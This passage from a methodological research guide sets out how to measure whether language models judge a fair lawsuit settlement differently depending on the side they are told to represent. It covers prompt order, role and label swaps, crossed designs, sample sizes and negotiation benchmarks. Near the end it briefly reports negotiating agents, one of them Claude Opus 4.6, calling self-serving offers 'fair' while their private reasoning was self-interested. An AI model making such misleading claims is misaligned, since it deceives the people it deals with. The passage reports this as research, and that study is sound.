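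A model may also give the same figure for opposite reasons. As plaintiff, it might call $33,000 fair because the driver was careless, though the injuries were modest. As defendant, it might call $33,000 fair because the injuries were serious, though the motorcyclist was speeding. *S* is zero, so by the definition there is no shift, even though the model weighed the evidence differently in each role. The 1993 experiment found this kind of difference in people. Stark and Milyavsky recount that students on each side remembered more arguments for their own position than for the other, and expected a judge to find their own arguments stronger. An experimenter could test for this difference by having the model rate, in each role, the 16 arguments that Autor describes from the 1995 experiment. If the ratings differed but the dollar figures did not, that would suggest that the model's estimates might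 diverge in a case where the arguments offset each other less closely.

A third model demands $80,000 in public as the plaintiff and offers $5,000 as the defendant, but privately gives $33,000 as the fair figure both times. Its side shift is zero, which is right because the public figures are bargaining moves. Offers and private views also differed among the students in Gächter and Riedl's study. Of those who made an opening offer, winners privately thought 66.7 percent was a fair share for the winner but asked for 71.6 percent, and losers thought 61.1 percent was fair but offered 52.4 percent. The opening offers were therefore about 19 points apart on average, while the same students' private views were less than 6 points apart. Measuring bias from the offers would have overstated it more than threefold.

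Even in private, a model may give an insincere estimate because it is still playing the advocate, and this is more likely if it was instructed to argue for a side. A shift of $14,000 does not show whether the estimate is sincere. Keeping the answer from the opponent removes one reason to exaggerate, but the answer also has no consequences for the model, and people do not always act as they say they would in a hypothetical situation. In an experiment that Konow reanalyses, people who imagined dividing $5 with a stranger said they would keep 61.7 percent on average, while those dividing a real $5 kept 77.8 percent.

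Experimenters can test whether the private figure predicts behaviour. In Vienna, losers who thought the winner deserved more also tended to make more generous opening offers. The relationship was weaker for winners and could have been due to chance. An experimenter could run the same check on a model by comparing its fairness estimates with the settlements it accepts. A close match would show that the estimate is relevant to bargaining, but it would not establish sincerity, since a model could play a role consistently throughout.

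*S* also doesn't show whose interest the shift serves. Stark and Milyavsky's students acted for a client, and their fairness judgments leaned toward that client's side. When a model represents a plaintiff, a positive shift could reflect a tendency to favour the client, the company that wrote the system message or whoever occupies the user slot. If all three are on the same side, these tendencies produce the same value of *S*. Separating the tendencies requires prompts in which the three parties have different interests.

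### How many runs and how many cases

Suppose an experimenter runs a model 20 times in each role on one case, and its answers within a role have a standard deviation of $10,000, which means that they typically fall about that far from their average. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the average that an unlimited number of runs would give. For each role it is $10,000 / √20, or about $2,240. The two roles' errors are independent, so their squares add, and the standard error of *S* is

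√(2,240² + 2,240²) ≈ $3,200.

A measured shift of $14,000 would then have a 95 percent margin of error of about $6,200, which puts it well above zero. Each of the two parts has the same standard error as *S* if the experimenter also runs the neutral prompt 20 times, but their errors are linked because both parts use the same baseline. If the neutral average is $2,000 too high, the plaintiff's part will be $2,000 too small and the defendant's part $2,000 too large.

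These calculations keep the sign of each difference because averaging the absolute gaps between paired runs would make a model with no side shift appear to have one. If answers have a roughly bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of $10,000, two runs of the same prompt differ by about $11,300 on average.

An average can also hide a split between two kinds of answer. Konow describes a survey in which students imagined having worked either seven or ten hours alongside someone who had worked the other amount. Those who imagined working seven hours were more than twice as likely to prefer equal pay. Much of the difference between the groups therefore came from people choosing a different rule. A model might also give two kinds of answer, calling $50,000 fair in half its runs as plaintiff and $32,000 in the other half. The average would be $41,000, a figure it never gave. A plot of the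 individual answers would show the split.

The $3,200 figure describes only one case. A model may favour its side strongly in a traffic accident and hardly at all in a lease dispute. The experiments with people have the same limitation. In the 26 control pairs that Babcock and colleagues studied, the gap in award predictions had a standard error of $3,956, which reflects only how the gap might vary if other students judged the same motorcycle accident.

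Suppose the experimenter uses 50 cases and the model's true shifts vary between them with a standard deviation of $20,000. Even if every shift were known exactly, the average would have a standard error of $20,000 / √50, or about $2,800. With 20 runs per role, the noise within each case raises this to about $2,900. Increasing the runs to 1,000 per role would only reduce it to about $2,800, whereas using 200 cases with 20 runs per role would halve it to about $1,400.

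An experimenter who can collect 2,000 answers should therefore spread them across many cases. Fifty cases with 20 runs per role and 500 cases with two runs per role both use 2,000 answers, but the second plan has the smaller standard error, about $1,000. However, it gives a poor estimate of the shift in any single case, which matters if the aim is to find the kinds of dispute in which a model is most biased. The cases also have to be different disputes. Five hundred copies of the motorcycle file with new names and addresses would all describe the same accident, so the standard error for lawsuits in general would be far larger than $1,000.

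## Assigning the role before or after the case facts in a prompt

A side shift shows that a model's role changes its fairness estimate, but not at what stage. A model told that it represents the plaintiff may process the testimony differently from the start, or it may process the testimony as a neutral reader would and favor its client only when it has to name a figure. An experimenter can test this by assigning the role before the case facts in some prompts and after them in others.

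| Order | What the context contains, from first to last |
|---|---|
| Role-first | Role, facts, question, fairness estimate |
| Facts-first | Facts, role, question, fairness estimate |
| Estimate-first | Facts, question, fairness estimate, role |

The 1995 lawsuit experiment compared only the role-first and estimate-first orders, so it could not separate the effect of reading in role from the effect of estimating in role. Adding the facts-first order can separate them, because the agent reads the facts without a role and then estimates with one.

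### Splitting the side shift

Suppose a model's side shift is $14,000 in the role-first order, $9,000 in the facts-first order and zero in the estimate-first order. Role-first and facts-first agents both estimate in role, but only the role-first agent reads in role, so reading in role accounts for the $5,000 between them. Facts-first and estimate-first agents both read without a role, but only the facts-first agent estimates in role, which accounts for the other $9,000:

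*S*(role-first) − *S*(estimate-first) = [*S*(role-first) − *S*(facts-first)] + [*S*(facts-first) − *S*(estimate-first)].

The $5,000 is the effect of reading in role on an agent that will also answer in role. Reading in role might have a smaller effect on its own if reading and answering in role reinforce each other. Measuring that would require an agent that reads in role and then estimates without a role. Engel and Glöckner came close to this with people by asking their interns for a neutral prediction after the advocate's task was over. A prompt can also announce that the role has ended, but the role assignment stays in the context and can still affect the answer.

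The split requires many more runs than a single side shift does. In the earlier example, 20 runs per role gave one shift a standard error of about $3,200. The standard error of the difference between two such shifts is about $4,500, so a $5,000 difference would be impossible to tell from chance. With 256 runs per role in each order, the standard error of the difference falls to $1,250.

### A first estimate that must show no shift

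In the estimate-first order, the model gives its estimate before the context mentions its side. The plaintiff's and defendant's prompts are identical up to that point, so the true shift is zero however biased the model is. This makes the first estimate a check on the experiment. If the measured gap is $12,000 with 20 runs per role, something has probably gone wrong. For example, the system message may already include an instruction to win for the motorcyclist, or the provider may have updated the model after the plaintiff runs.

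A program can catch leaks in the text more directly by comparing the two prompts before it sends them. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) did this for an experiment on how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones, and confirmed that each pair of conversations differed in exactly one token. Once the prompts pass this check, the experimenter can pool the first estimates from both sides as a neutral baseline.

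A result that has to be zero provides no information about the model's sense of fairness. The 1995 design lacked a second estimate, but we can easily add one by asking the model the same question again after it learns its side. Suppose these second estimates average $34,500 when the model is the plaintiff and $31,500 when it is the defendant, a shift of $3,000. Without the first question and answer, this would be a facts-first prompt, for which the shift was $9,000, so the earlier exchange must have reduced the shift by $6,000.

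### What order changes inside a model

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a plain account of how a model processes a prompt. In each of several dozen layers, the model computes an internal state (a long list of numbers) for every token position. An operation called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at other positions. In a decoder, the usual design for chat models, attention is causal: a position can draw only on earlier ones. If *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ are the tokens up to position *t*, the state there is

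*h*ₜ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ).

When the facts come first, the prompt is the same for both sides up to the end of the case file, so the model's internal states for the facts are also the same, and the role cannot change them afterwards. A student who becomes the plaintiff after reading the file can reinterpret a witness's words from memory, but a model that answers immediately can't. Its estimate can still depend on the side, because the positions after the role can draw on both the role and the facts.

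The $9,000 for estimating in role may therefore be more than a markup on a neutral figure. While producing the estimate, the model might draw heavily on the testimony about the driver's carelessness and hardly at all on that about the motorcyclist's speed. Babcock and Loewenstein attributed the bias in people to this kind of selective weighing. Putting the facts first rules out only the possibility that the role altered the model's internal states for the facts themselves.

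Laubrock's experiments suggest that much can go wrong at this late stage. He asked six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) whether German texts came from a person or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Simple classifiers could separate the two kinds of text using the models' internal states, but the models' own answers did not separate them and often ranked them in the wrong order. Laubrock also had intermediate versions of two models, and he copied internal states from one version to another. From the middle layers onward, copying the states at positions after the text transferred the change in answers, while copying the states of the text itself did not. Training caused that change, not an assigned role, but the result shows that two versions of a model can give different answers without the difference lying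 in how they represent the text. It would therefore not be surprising if assigning a role after the facts caused a large shift in answers.

The order of a prompt can also greatly affect ordinary comprehension. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave multiple-choice reading questions to 21 small decoder models. The models answered 69.3 percent correctly when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5 percent when it came last. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed almost no gap. The decoders could repeat the options about equally well in either order, so they hadn't forgotten them. Ok and Lee propose that when the passage comes last, the model has already computed the states of the options without it and must do all the matching in the final step.

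These results concern accuracy, not fairness, but they give a reason to doubt that assigning the role first must produce the larger shift. When the role comes first, the model computes its internal states for the role before processing any of the case facts. When the facts come first, it computes those states with all the facts available, which might make the role more effective. The part of the shift due to reading the facts in role would then be negative.

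Ok and Lee also blocked the options from attending to the passage when the passage came first, and accuracy fell to 42.5 percent. A similar block could create the missing agent, which reads the facts in role but estimates without one. With an open-weight model, an experimenter could run the role-first prompt and stop every position after the facts from attending to the role. Any remaining shift in the estimate would have to come through the model's hidden states at the fact tokens. It would show that the role had changed those states, but not that the model had weighed the testimony in its client's favour, because the states may simply carry a trace of the role from which later positions could recover which side the agent is on.

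### Reasoning text and second readings

So far we have assumed that the model answers immediately. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning comes after both the role and the facts, whichever order the prompt uses. An agent for the plaintiff can therefore restate the testimony in role even when it read the facts first. This may shrink or eliminate the difference between role-first and facts-first prompts.

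In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven commercial models the same prompt twice in a single message, so that the second copy could draw on all of the first. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gain came from the repeated content. When the models did reason step by step, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 tests and hurt in one. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt anyway.

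The second reading need not cover the whole case. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict and kept most of the benefit of full repetition. An agent given the facts before its role might therefore need only a few sentences of reasoning about the key testimony to have, in effect, read the case in role.

Ok and Lee's results fit this account. When they asked their 21 models to think step by step, the gap between the two orders fell from 14.7 points to 7.5. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a commercial Google model, it fell from 11.8 points to 2.0.

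Other studies disagree about whether reasoning removes the effects of order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models of many sizes on multiple-choice and document questions, and describes those with a thinking mode as "almost immune". In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, asking four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to explain themselves before choosing between options increased the position bias in all four and reversed its direction in one. Poor reasoning in small models may explain part of this disagreement, but not all of it, because *Tampered ML* (2026) found order effects in some of the more capable models too. When these models had to tell an original machine-learning study from a copy with a planted flaw, the order of presentation changed their choices, their confidence and the length of their reasoning. Deciding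 on a fair settlement requires judgment and has no single right answer, so the near-immunity reported for factual questions may not carry over.

An experimenter should therefore run each order with reasoning off and on, where the model allows it. Equal shifts with reasoning on are ambiguous without the reasoning-off results for comparison. Suppose that without reasoning, the shift is $14,000 when the role comes before the facts and $9,000 when it comes after. If both shifts are $14,000 with reasoning, the model has probably gone over the facts again in role. If both are $9,000, reasoning has more likely removed the effect of the biased first reading.

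### Evidence order in GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

The order of the facts within a case file can affect a model's legal judgment even when the model has not been assigned a side. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case opened with the charges, followed by one block of evidence suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The model then rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), giving only the number.

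Bessis and colleagues varied which block came last. In half of the conditions, the model also gave an intermediate rating after the first block. Each model completed 720 separate trials under the basic instructions, with the case, order and rating procedure chosen at random. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and lay people.

| | Innocence evidence last | Guilt evidence last | Difference |
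|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

All three showed a recency effect, giving more weight to the evidence they saw last. The effect was much weaker in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. The smallest differences between raw averages are unreliable because the random draws gave the groups slightly different mixes of cases. But GPT-5.2's recency effect remained clearly significant in an analysis that adjusted for the case.

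The intermediate rating raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the innocence evidence came last and by 1.27 when the guilt evidence did. It raised GPT-5.2's final rating only when the guilt evidence came last. In people, it moved the final rating further toward whichever evidence came last.

Asking the models to be careful did not reliably reduce the recency effect. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason thoroughly reduced its effect by 0.32 points without removing it, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its effect by 0.39 points.

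No model in this experiment represented a side, so the results contain no side shift. If the plaintiff's agent and the defendant's agent receive the same file in the same order, a recency effect in the evidence should raise or lower both estimates, and much of it will cancel in the difference between them, but not if each agent's prompt ends with its own side's evidence. The intermediate rating affected the later rating even though no model had a side, so asking for an estimate before assigning the role may also change the second estimate. An experimenter should therefore compare the two sides' second estimates with each other, not with the first estimates.

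### What else moves with the role

Bessis and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the evidence also changed its position in the prompt, so they could not separate the effect of argument order from a tendency to favour certain positions. Moving the role assignment has the same problem and changes several other things.

The order of the prompt changes how far the role is from the question. In the role-first order, 27 pages of testimony may separate them, while in the facts-first order the role comes immediately before the question. Bessis and colleagues suggest filler text as a control. Here, filler as long as the case file would go between the role and the question in the facts-first prompt.

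Filler can itself change a model's answers. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, placed short, irrelevant passages before tasks. A neutral passage about working arrangements raised the models' preference for remote work by almost 8 percentage points. In a shopping task, positive reviews of the worse product made models 19 points more likely to choose it, and negative reviews made them 17 points more likely. Filler that mentions only the motorcyclist could therefore favour one side whatever its content. The full stops that Leviathan and colleagues used are safer.

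Restating the role in one line just before the question in both prompts avoids the need for filler. The role-first prompt then contains role, facts, role and question, and the facts-first prompt contains facts, role, role and question. The last mention of the role is equally close to the question in both, but only the role-first agent processes the facts after being assigned its role. Both prompts need the repetition because repeating an instruction can itself strengthen its effect. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested identical instructions in four arrangements, and models complied 65 percent of the time when the instruction appeared repeatedly but only 26 percent when it appeared in a tool description.

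**System or user message.** A developer would naturally put the role in the system message when it comes first, but usually has to put it in a user message when it follows the facts. The type of message can matter even when the words are the same. *Position is Power* (2025) reports that, across six commercial models, demographic information led to more biased descriptions of people when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt.

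However, the direction of the effect depends on the task. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models incompatible instructions. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the models followed a policy less often when it was in an opening system message than when the same text was in an opening user message with a label naming its source. This held for every model, with reasoning on or off, and the difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Since the direction is hard to predict, the best control is to put the role in a user message in all three orders and leave the system message unchanged.

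**Number of messages.** Splitting a prompt into several messages can change which instruction a model follows. In the same experiments, models followed the first of two conflicting instructions between 72 and 95 percent of the time when both were in one message, but between 23 and 63 percent of the time when each had its own. The effect on a side shift may be smaller, because a role and a case file do not contradict each other. A simple control is to use the same number of messages in every order, with the role and the facts always in separate ones.

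This is harder for the estimate-first order, because the model gives an extra reply before it is assigned a role. The other orders need an extra exchange at the same point, such as a question about how many witnesses testified. Bessis and colleagues propose a neutral question like this for their own design, to test whether an intermediate judgment matters because of its content or only because the model has already replied once.

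If an agent estimates a figure before learning which side it is on, that figure is still in its context afterward. Armstrong's experiment shows that an earlier answer can influence later ones even when nobody asks for consistency. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own previous answer to a question, such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how this changed its answer to a different question about chess. The first answer affected the second in all 22 open-weight models he tested. These were one-word answers without reasoning, so the size of the effect on dollar amounts is unknown.

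The same method would work for settlements. The experimenter could insert $20,000 as the model's first estimate in some runs and $45,000 in others, then compare the second estimates. If those average $28,000 and $38,000, a $25,000 difference in the first estimate has moved the second by $10,000. The agent should be on the same side in every run, so that only the inserted figure changes.

An experimenter can also hide the first figure from the model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used the fact that a model, unlike a person, can answer a question and then face it again with no memory of its answer. They found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in their first answers and resisted changing them. If a model's second estimates show a larger side shift when the first figure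 is hidden, seeing that figure was reducing the bias.

### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations make different predictions for a model that answers without reasoning. Under biased reading, the role changes how the model processes the facts. Under biased answering, the role affects only the step from the facts to the figure. Under plain recency, text near the question has more influence, whatever it contains, so a role has more effect when it comes after the facts.

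| Explanation | Role-first shift | Facts-first shift | Estimate-first, before the role | Estimate-first, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased reading | Positive | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Biased answering | Positive | The same | Zero | Positive, unless the first figure holds it back |
| Plain recency | Small | Larger | Zero | Positive, unless the first figure holds it back |

None of these explanations alone would produce the invented shifts of $14,000 with the role first and $9,000 with the facts first. Biased reading would leave no shift in the facts-first order, biased answering would make the two shifts equal, and recency would make the facts-first shift larger. A mixture of biased reading and biased answering fits, but recency could make the reading effect look smaller than it is. If placing the role last adds $3,000 to the facts-first shift, that shift would otherwise be $6,000,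 and reading in role would account for $8,000 instead of $5,000.

Position could also have effects other than recency. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier research in which models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long context and worst when it was in the middle. A role at the start of the prompt might then be about as effective as one at the end, and putting a long set of bargaining rules before the role could weaken it by pushing it toward the middle.

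A fourth prompt, with the facts, then the role, then the facts again, and then the question, would help to separate the explanations. If biased reading causes the shift, the shift should be larger than with the ordinary facts-first order, because the model now processes a copy of the facts after it has been given the role. If biased answering is the cause, the shift should stay the same. If recency is the cause, the shift should be smaller, because the role is further from the question. Repetition might also help the model understand the case, which would change its estimates for reasons unrelated to its side. A prompt with both copies of the facts before the role would measure that effect.

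Published tests of these orders on language models are hard to find. The studies of prompt order measured accuracy, obedience or guilt ratings, and none compared placing a litigant's role before the case file with placing it after. They make it plausible that a role's position matters, but they don't show how many dollars of a side shift come from reading the facts in role.

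## Swapping roles and swapping labels

Babcock and colleagues describe a simple role-swap experiment about pay by Messick and Sentis (1979). The experimenters told some participants that they had worked ten hours on a task and another person seven, and told the rest the reverse. In both versions, the seven-hour worker had received $25, and participants had to say how much the ten-hour worker should get. On average, they said $35.24 when they had worked the ten hours themselves and $30.29 when the other person had.

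Only the participant's role in the story changed between the two versions. The hours and the $25 were the same, so they can't explain the $4.95 gap. Pay for participants who had worked seven hours was fixed at $25, so they couldn't raise it by naming a low figure.

At the seven-hour worker's hourly rate, ten hours would earn $35.71. People judging their own ten hours gave an average close to that, while people judging someone else's gave an average about halfway between that and equal pay. But Konow's account of what appears to be the same survey suggests that many of the seven-hour workers preferred equal pay. The swap shows that a person's position affects the judgment, but it doesn't show how.

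Messick and Sentis compared different people, because anyone who had answered from one position would remember it when answering from the other. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, but some of the gap may still come from chance differences between them. A language model can answer from each position without remembering its answer from the other.

### Fresh contexts and shared contexts

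In a fresh-context swap, the experimenter starts a new context for every run, so nothing from the plaintiff's run reaches the defendant's. If the software saves notes from earlier conversations, the experimenter has to turn that feature off.

People find it hard to set aside a role they have played. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) had participants negotiate the sale of a company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The agents gave public valuations on behalf of their clients, then had to give the experimenters private valuations that were as impartial as possible. An agent earned a $3 bonus if the private valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of eight professors had given the company. Moore and colleagues report that having been an advocate still biased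 the private valuations.

They discuss two possible causes. People may revise their beliefs to match a position they have already taken, or arguments for their own side may come to mind more easily. These agents only had to become neutral, whereas in a full role swap they would have had to represent the other side. Someone who can't return to neutral after holding one role is unlikely, after a swap, to give the same figure as an opponent who has never held that first role.

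An experimenter can create a similar situation for a model by swapping its role within one conversation. Suppose the model averages $41,000 in fresh runs as the plaintiff and $27,000 in fresh runs as the defendant. The experimenter then continues the plaintiff's conversations, tells the model that it now represents the defendant, and asks the question again. If these second answers average $37,000, the difference within the conversation is only $4,000, although the side shift is still $14,000. The rest is carryover from the earlier exchange:

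carryover = F(defendant, after plaintiff) − F(defendant, fresh) = $37,000 − $27,000 = $10,000.

Several things could cause this carryover. The first figure, the original role assignment and any arguments the model wrote for the plaintiff are still in the context, and Armstrong's experiment showed that an earlier answer can influence a later one. Two nearly identical questions in a row also resemble a consistency test, which might lead the model to repeat its figure. A swap within one conversation therefore measures both consistency with the earlier answer and the effect of the new side, and here it would give less than a third of the true side shift.

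Half of the conversations should start with the defendant's role, since carryover may be stronger in one direction. In another set, the experimenter should ask the question twice without changing the side, because repeating a question may itself change the answer. The first answer in every conversation comes from a fresh context, so comparing first answers between the two roles also measures the ordinary side shift without extra runs. To see what causes the carryover, the experimenter can delete the first figure in some runs and the earlier arguments in others.

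Carryover matters in practice when one conversation covers both sides. For example, a lawyer might have a model draft the plaintiff's demand and then ask it what the defendant should reasonably pay. But the fresh-context swap is the right way to measure self-serving fairness.

### Why role swaps need label swaps

Even in fresh contexts, changing "You represent the plaintiff" to "You represent the defendant" changes both the word for the client and whether the client would receive money or pay it. A model may associate "plaintiff" with a victim and "seller" with a high price, since sellers in its training text often ask for one. The party that comes first in the prompt may also have an advantage.

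A label that raises both agents' estimates equally cancels out of the side shift, as general sympathy for plaintiffs does. A label is a problem when it affects an agent because it describes that agent's own client. For example, a model representing "the plaintiff" might name a high figure because plaintiffs usually ask for a lot, even if its client were the one who had to pay.

The order in which the parties are named can cause the same problem. Suppose one prompt begins "You represent the motorcyclist in a dispute with the driver" and the other begins "You represent the driver in a dispute with the motorcyclist." The client comes first both times, so the order changes with the side. Any advantage from being named first then adds to the measured side shift. Using the same order in both prompts prevents this, although an agent may still respond differently depending on whether its client comes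 first or second.

A label swap exchanges the two sides' labels but keeps their interests the same. In some disputes, a person who expects a claim can sue first and ask the court to declare that she owes nothing. If the driver does this, she becomes the plaintiff and the motorcyclist becomes the defendant, but any payment would still go from her to him. This swap also changes who went to court first, which may affect the model's judgment. Calling them "Party A" and "Party B" avoids this problem, but A still comes before B, so the experimenter should also exchange the letters, as well as any personal names.

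Buyers and sellers are harder to relabel, since a person who hands over a car for cash can't sensibly be called its buyer. Currency trades avoid this problem because someone who sells euros for dollars is also buying dollars, so both labels fit both traders.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the experimenter runs every combination of side, label, party order and timing. With two settings of each, that makes 16 prompts. The table shows invented average estimates for the motorcycle case, with two prompts in each row. It omits the estimate-first prompts, in which the agent gives its first estimate before it has a side. Because the plaintiff label moves between the parties, the side shift here is always the estimate of the motorcyclist's agent minus that of the driver's agent.

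| Timing | Plaintiff | First party in the prompt | Motorcyclist's agent | Driver's agent | Side shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-first | Motorcyclist | Motorcyclist | $41,000 | $27,000 | $14,000 |
| Role-first | Motorcyclist | Driver | $39,000 | $27,000 | $12,000 |
| Role-first | Driver | Motorcyclist | $36,000 | $28,000 | $8,000 |
| Role-first | Driver | Driver | $34,000 | $28,000 | $6,000 |
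| Facts-first | Motorcyclist | Motorcyclist | $38,500 | $29,500 | $9,000 |
| Facts-first | Motorcyclist | Driver | $36,500 | $29,500 | $7,000 |
| Facts-first | Driver | Motorcyclist | $33,500 | $30,500 | $3,000 |
| Facts-first | Driver | Driver | $31,500 | $30,500 | $1,000 |

The first row alone gives a side shift of $14,000, but the average across all four role-first rows is $10,000. The usual labels account for $3,000 of the difference, and the usual party order accounts for the other $1,000. Each comparison below removes or measures a different influence.

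| Comparison | Result | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents in a single row | $1,000 to $14,000 | Removes anything that changes both estimates equally, such as sympathy for whoever is the plaintiff |
| Average shift over the four role-first rows | $10,000 | Also balances out the effects of the client's label and place in the order |
| Average shift with the motorcyclist as plaintiff, minus the average with the driver as plaintiff | $10,500 − $4,500 = $6,000 | Measures how much the shift depends on the labels |
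| Average shift with the motorcyclist first, minus the average with the driver first | $8,500 − $6,500 = $2,000 | Measures how much the shift depends on party order |
| Average role-first shift minus average facts-first shift | $10,000 − $5,000 = $5,000 | Measures the effect of timing with labels and party order balanced |

Averaging works here because being the plaintiff raises an agent's estimate by as much as being the defendant lowers it. If the two effects were unequal, some of the label's influence would remain in the average. The experimenter should therefore publish all eight shifts. The experimenter should also assign roles in the same kind of message throughout, because a model may favour whichever party appears as its user.

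Crossing the factors takes fewer runs than testing them one at a time because every run contributes to every comparison. Suppose each prompt gets 20 runs, or 320 in total, and answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of $10,000. The average role-first shift then has a standard error of about $1,600, and the differences due to labels, party order and timing each have one of about $2,200. The $6,000 label effect would be clearly distinguishable from chance and the $5,000 timing effect barely distinguishable, but the $2,000 order effect would not be. Three separate experiments with the same precision would need 320 runs each.

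Moore and colleagues used a smaller crossed design with 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five ambiguous accounting problems, imagining that either the company or an outside investor had hired them. Half decided whether to approve the company's accounts before giving their own valuation, and half did the reverse. Auditors in the company role approved the accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent in the investor role. Question order did not detectably change approval rates or the effect of the role. With only 130 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest interaction between role and question order.

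### How negotiation studies use swaps

Studies of language-model negotiators often swap roles, usually to make comparisons between models fair. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, which tested models from the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation, averaged its results over both sides. When a model bargained with a copy of itself over a single issue on which the two sides' interests were opposed, one copy's gain was the other's loss, so the average payoff from an agreement was always exactly 0.5. It would have been 0.5 even if the copy playing the landlord had won every rent negotiation.

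Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, kept the roles separate. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, 13 models bargained over prices with an opponent programmed with fixed rules. Each model played the same 1,800 episodes, half as buyer and half as seller, and made the first offer in half the episodes in each role. Each side had a private limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. When a deal was possible, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the limits the model captured.

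Twelve of the 13 models captured more as sellers than as buyers in the deals they closed. The median difference was 3.7 percentage points, and the largest was 13.6, for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, capturing 6.3 points less as a seller. For three models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the sellers' advantage came from holding out for better prices, so they lost some deals. GLM-5.1 closed every feasible deal as a buyer but only 90.2 percent as a seller.

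Zhang and colleagues could not tell which of two explanations was right. Models may associate sellers with high demands more strongly than they associate buyers with low offers, or the range of permitted prices may give sellers more room for an extreme opening. Suppose prices can run from $0 to $100, the seller needs at least $30 and the buyer will pay at most $50. The seller can open $50 above the buyer's maximum, but the buyer can open only $30 below the seller's minimum.

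An experimenter could separate the explanations by reversing the price scale. In the reversed example, the seller needs at least $50 and the buyer will pay at most $70, so the buyer now has more room. The advantage should pass to the buyer if it came from the price range, but stay with the seller if it came from what models associate with sellers. A currency trade with exchanged labels would test the same thing by changing the words and keeping the numbers the same.

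Liang and Xu had models bargain over supply contracts, giving buyers and sellers different prompts with the same structure. They warn that the resulting shares of the profit describe behaviour under those prompts and are not "prompt-free estimates of intrinsic bargaining bias". Their role reversals support the warning. Against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 captured 43.0 percent of the profit as a buyer and 45.7 percent as a seller. Against Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, it captured 66.4 percent as a buyer but only about 41 percent as a seller. The difference between roles depended on the opponent, so it can't be a fixed property of GPT-5.2.

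### Why a gap in bargaining outcomes is not a side shift

Suppose a model's estimate of a fair settlement is $41,000 when it is the plaintiff and $27,000 when it is the defendant. If two copies of it bargain and concede at the same speed, they settle at the midpoint, $34,000, and the settlement doesn't reveal the $14,000 side shift. Suppose another model's estimate is $33,000 in both roles, but it concedes slowly as the plaintiff and quickly as the defendant. Two copies of this model might settle at $45,000, which looks like a strong bias toward the plaintiff even though the side shift is zero.

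Models bargain differently in different roles. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a simulated market in which sellers run by a small GPT model submitted about three times as many orders as buyers, mostly with small price improvements. Buyers often made no offer, but when they did, they improved the price by more, so a larger share of their orders led to a trade. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), giving information only to the seller helped the buyer, because seller agents made concessions without getting anything in return. These differences could all occur even if the buyer and seller agreed on a fair price.

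Changing who has information can reverse which role does better. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in simulated sales of inexpensive goods. When only the seller had full information, the buyer captured more of the available surplus in all five. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer's share was 41 percentage points larger than the seller's. When only the buyer had full information, the seller captured more. A fixed belief that one's own side deserves more should not, by itself, produce this reversal.

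An agent's statements to its opponent about fairness are not fairness estimates either. In one TERMS-Bench negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 opened as the seller at $88 and called this "a fair starting point". Its own limit was $49.60, and the buyer's, which it could not see, was $82.60. It later came down to $79, which the buyer accepted. Liang and Xu used a language model to find cases in which an agent appealed to fairness in its messages while its private reasoning was self-interested. Among Google agents, this mismatch was 9.3 percentage points less common in buyers than in sellers, but among Qwen agents it was 8.7 points more common in buyers. Counting appeals to fairness could therefore produce a difference between roles even if the agents' private estimates were the same.

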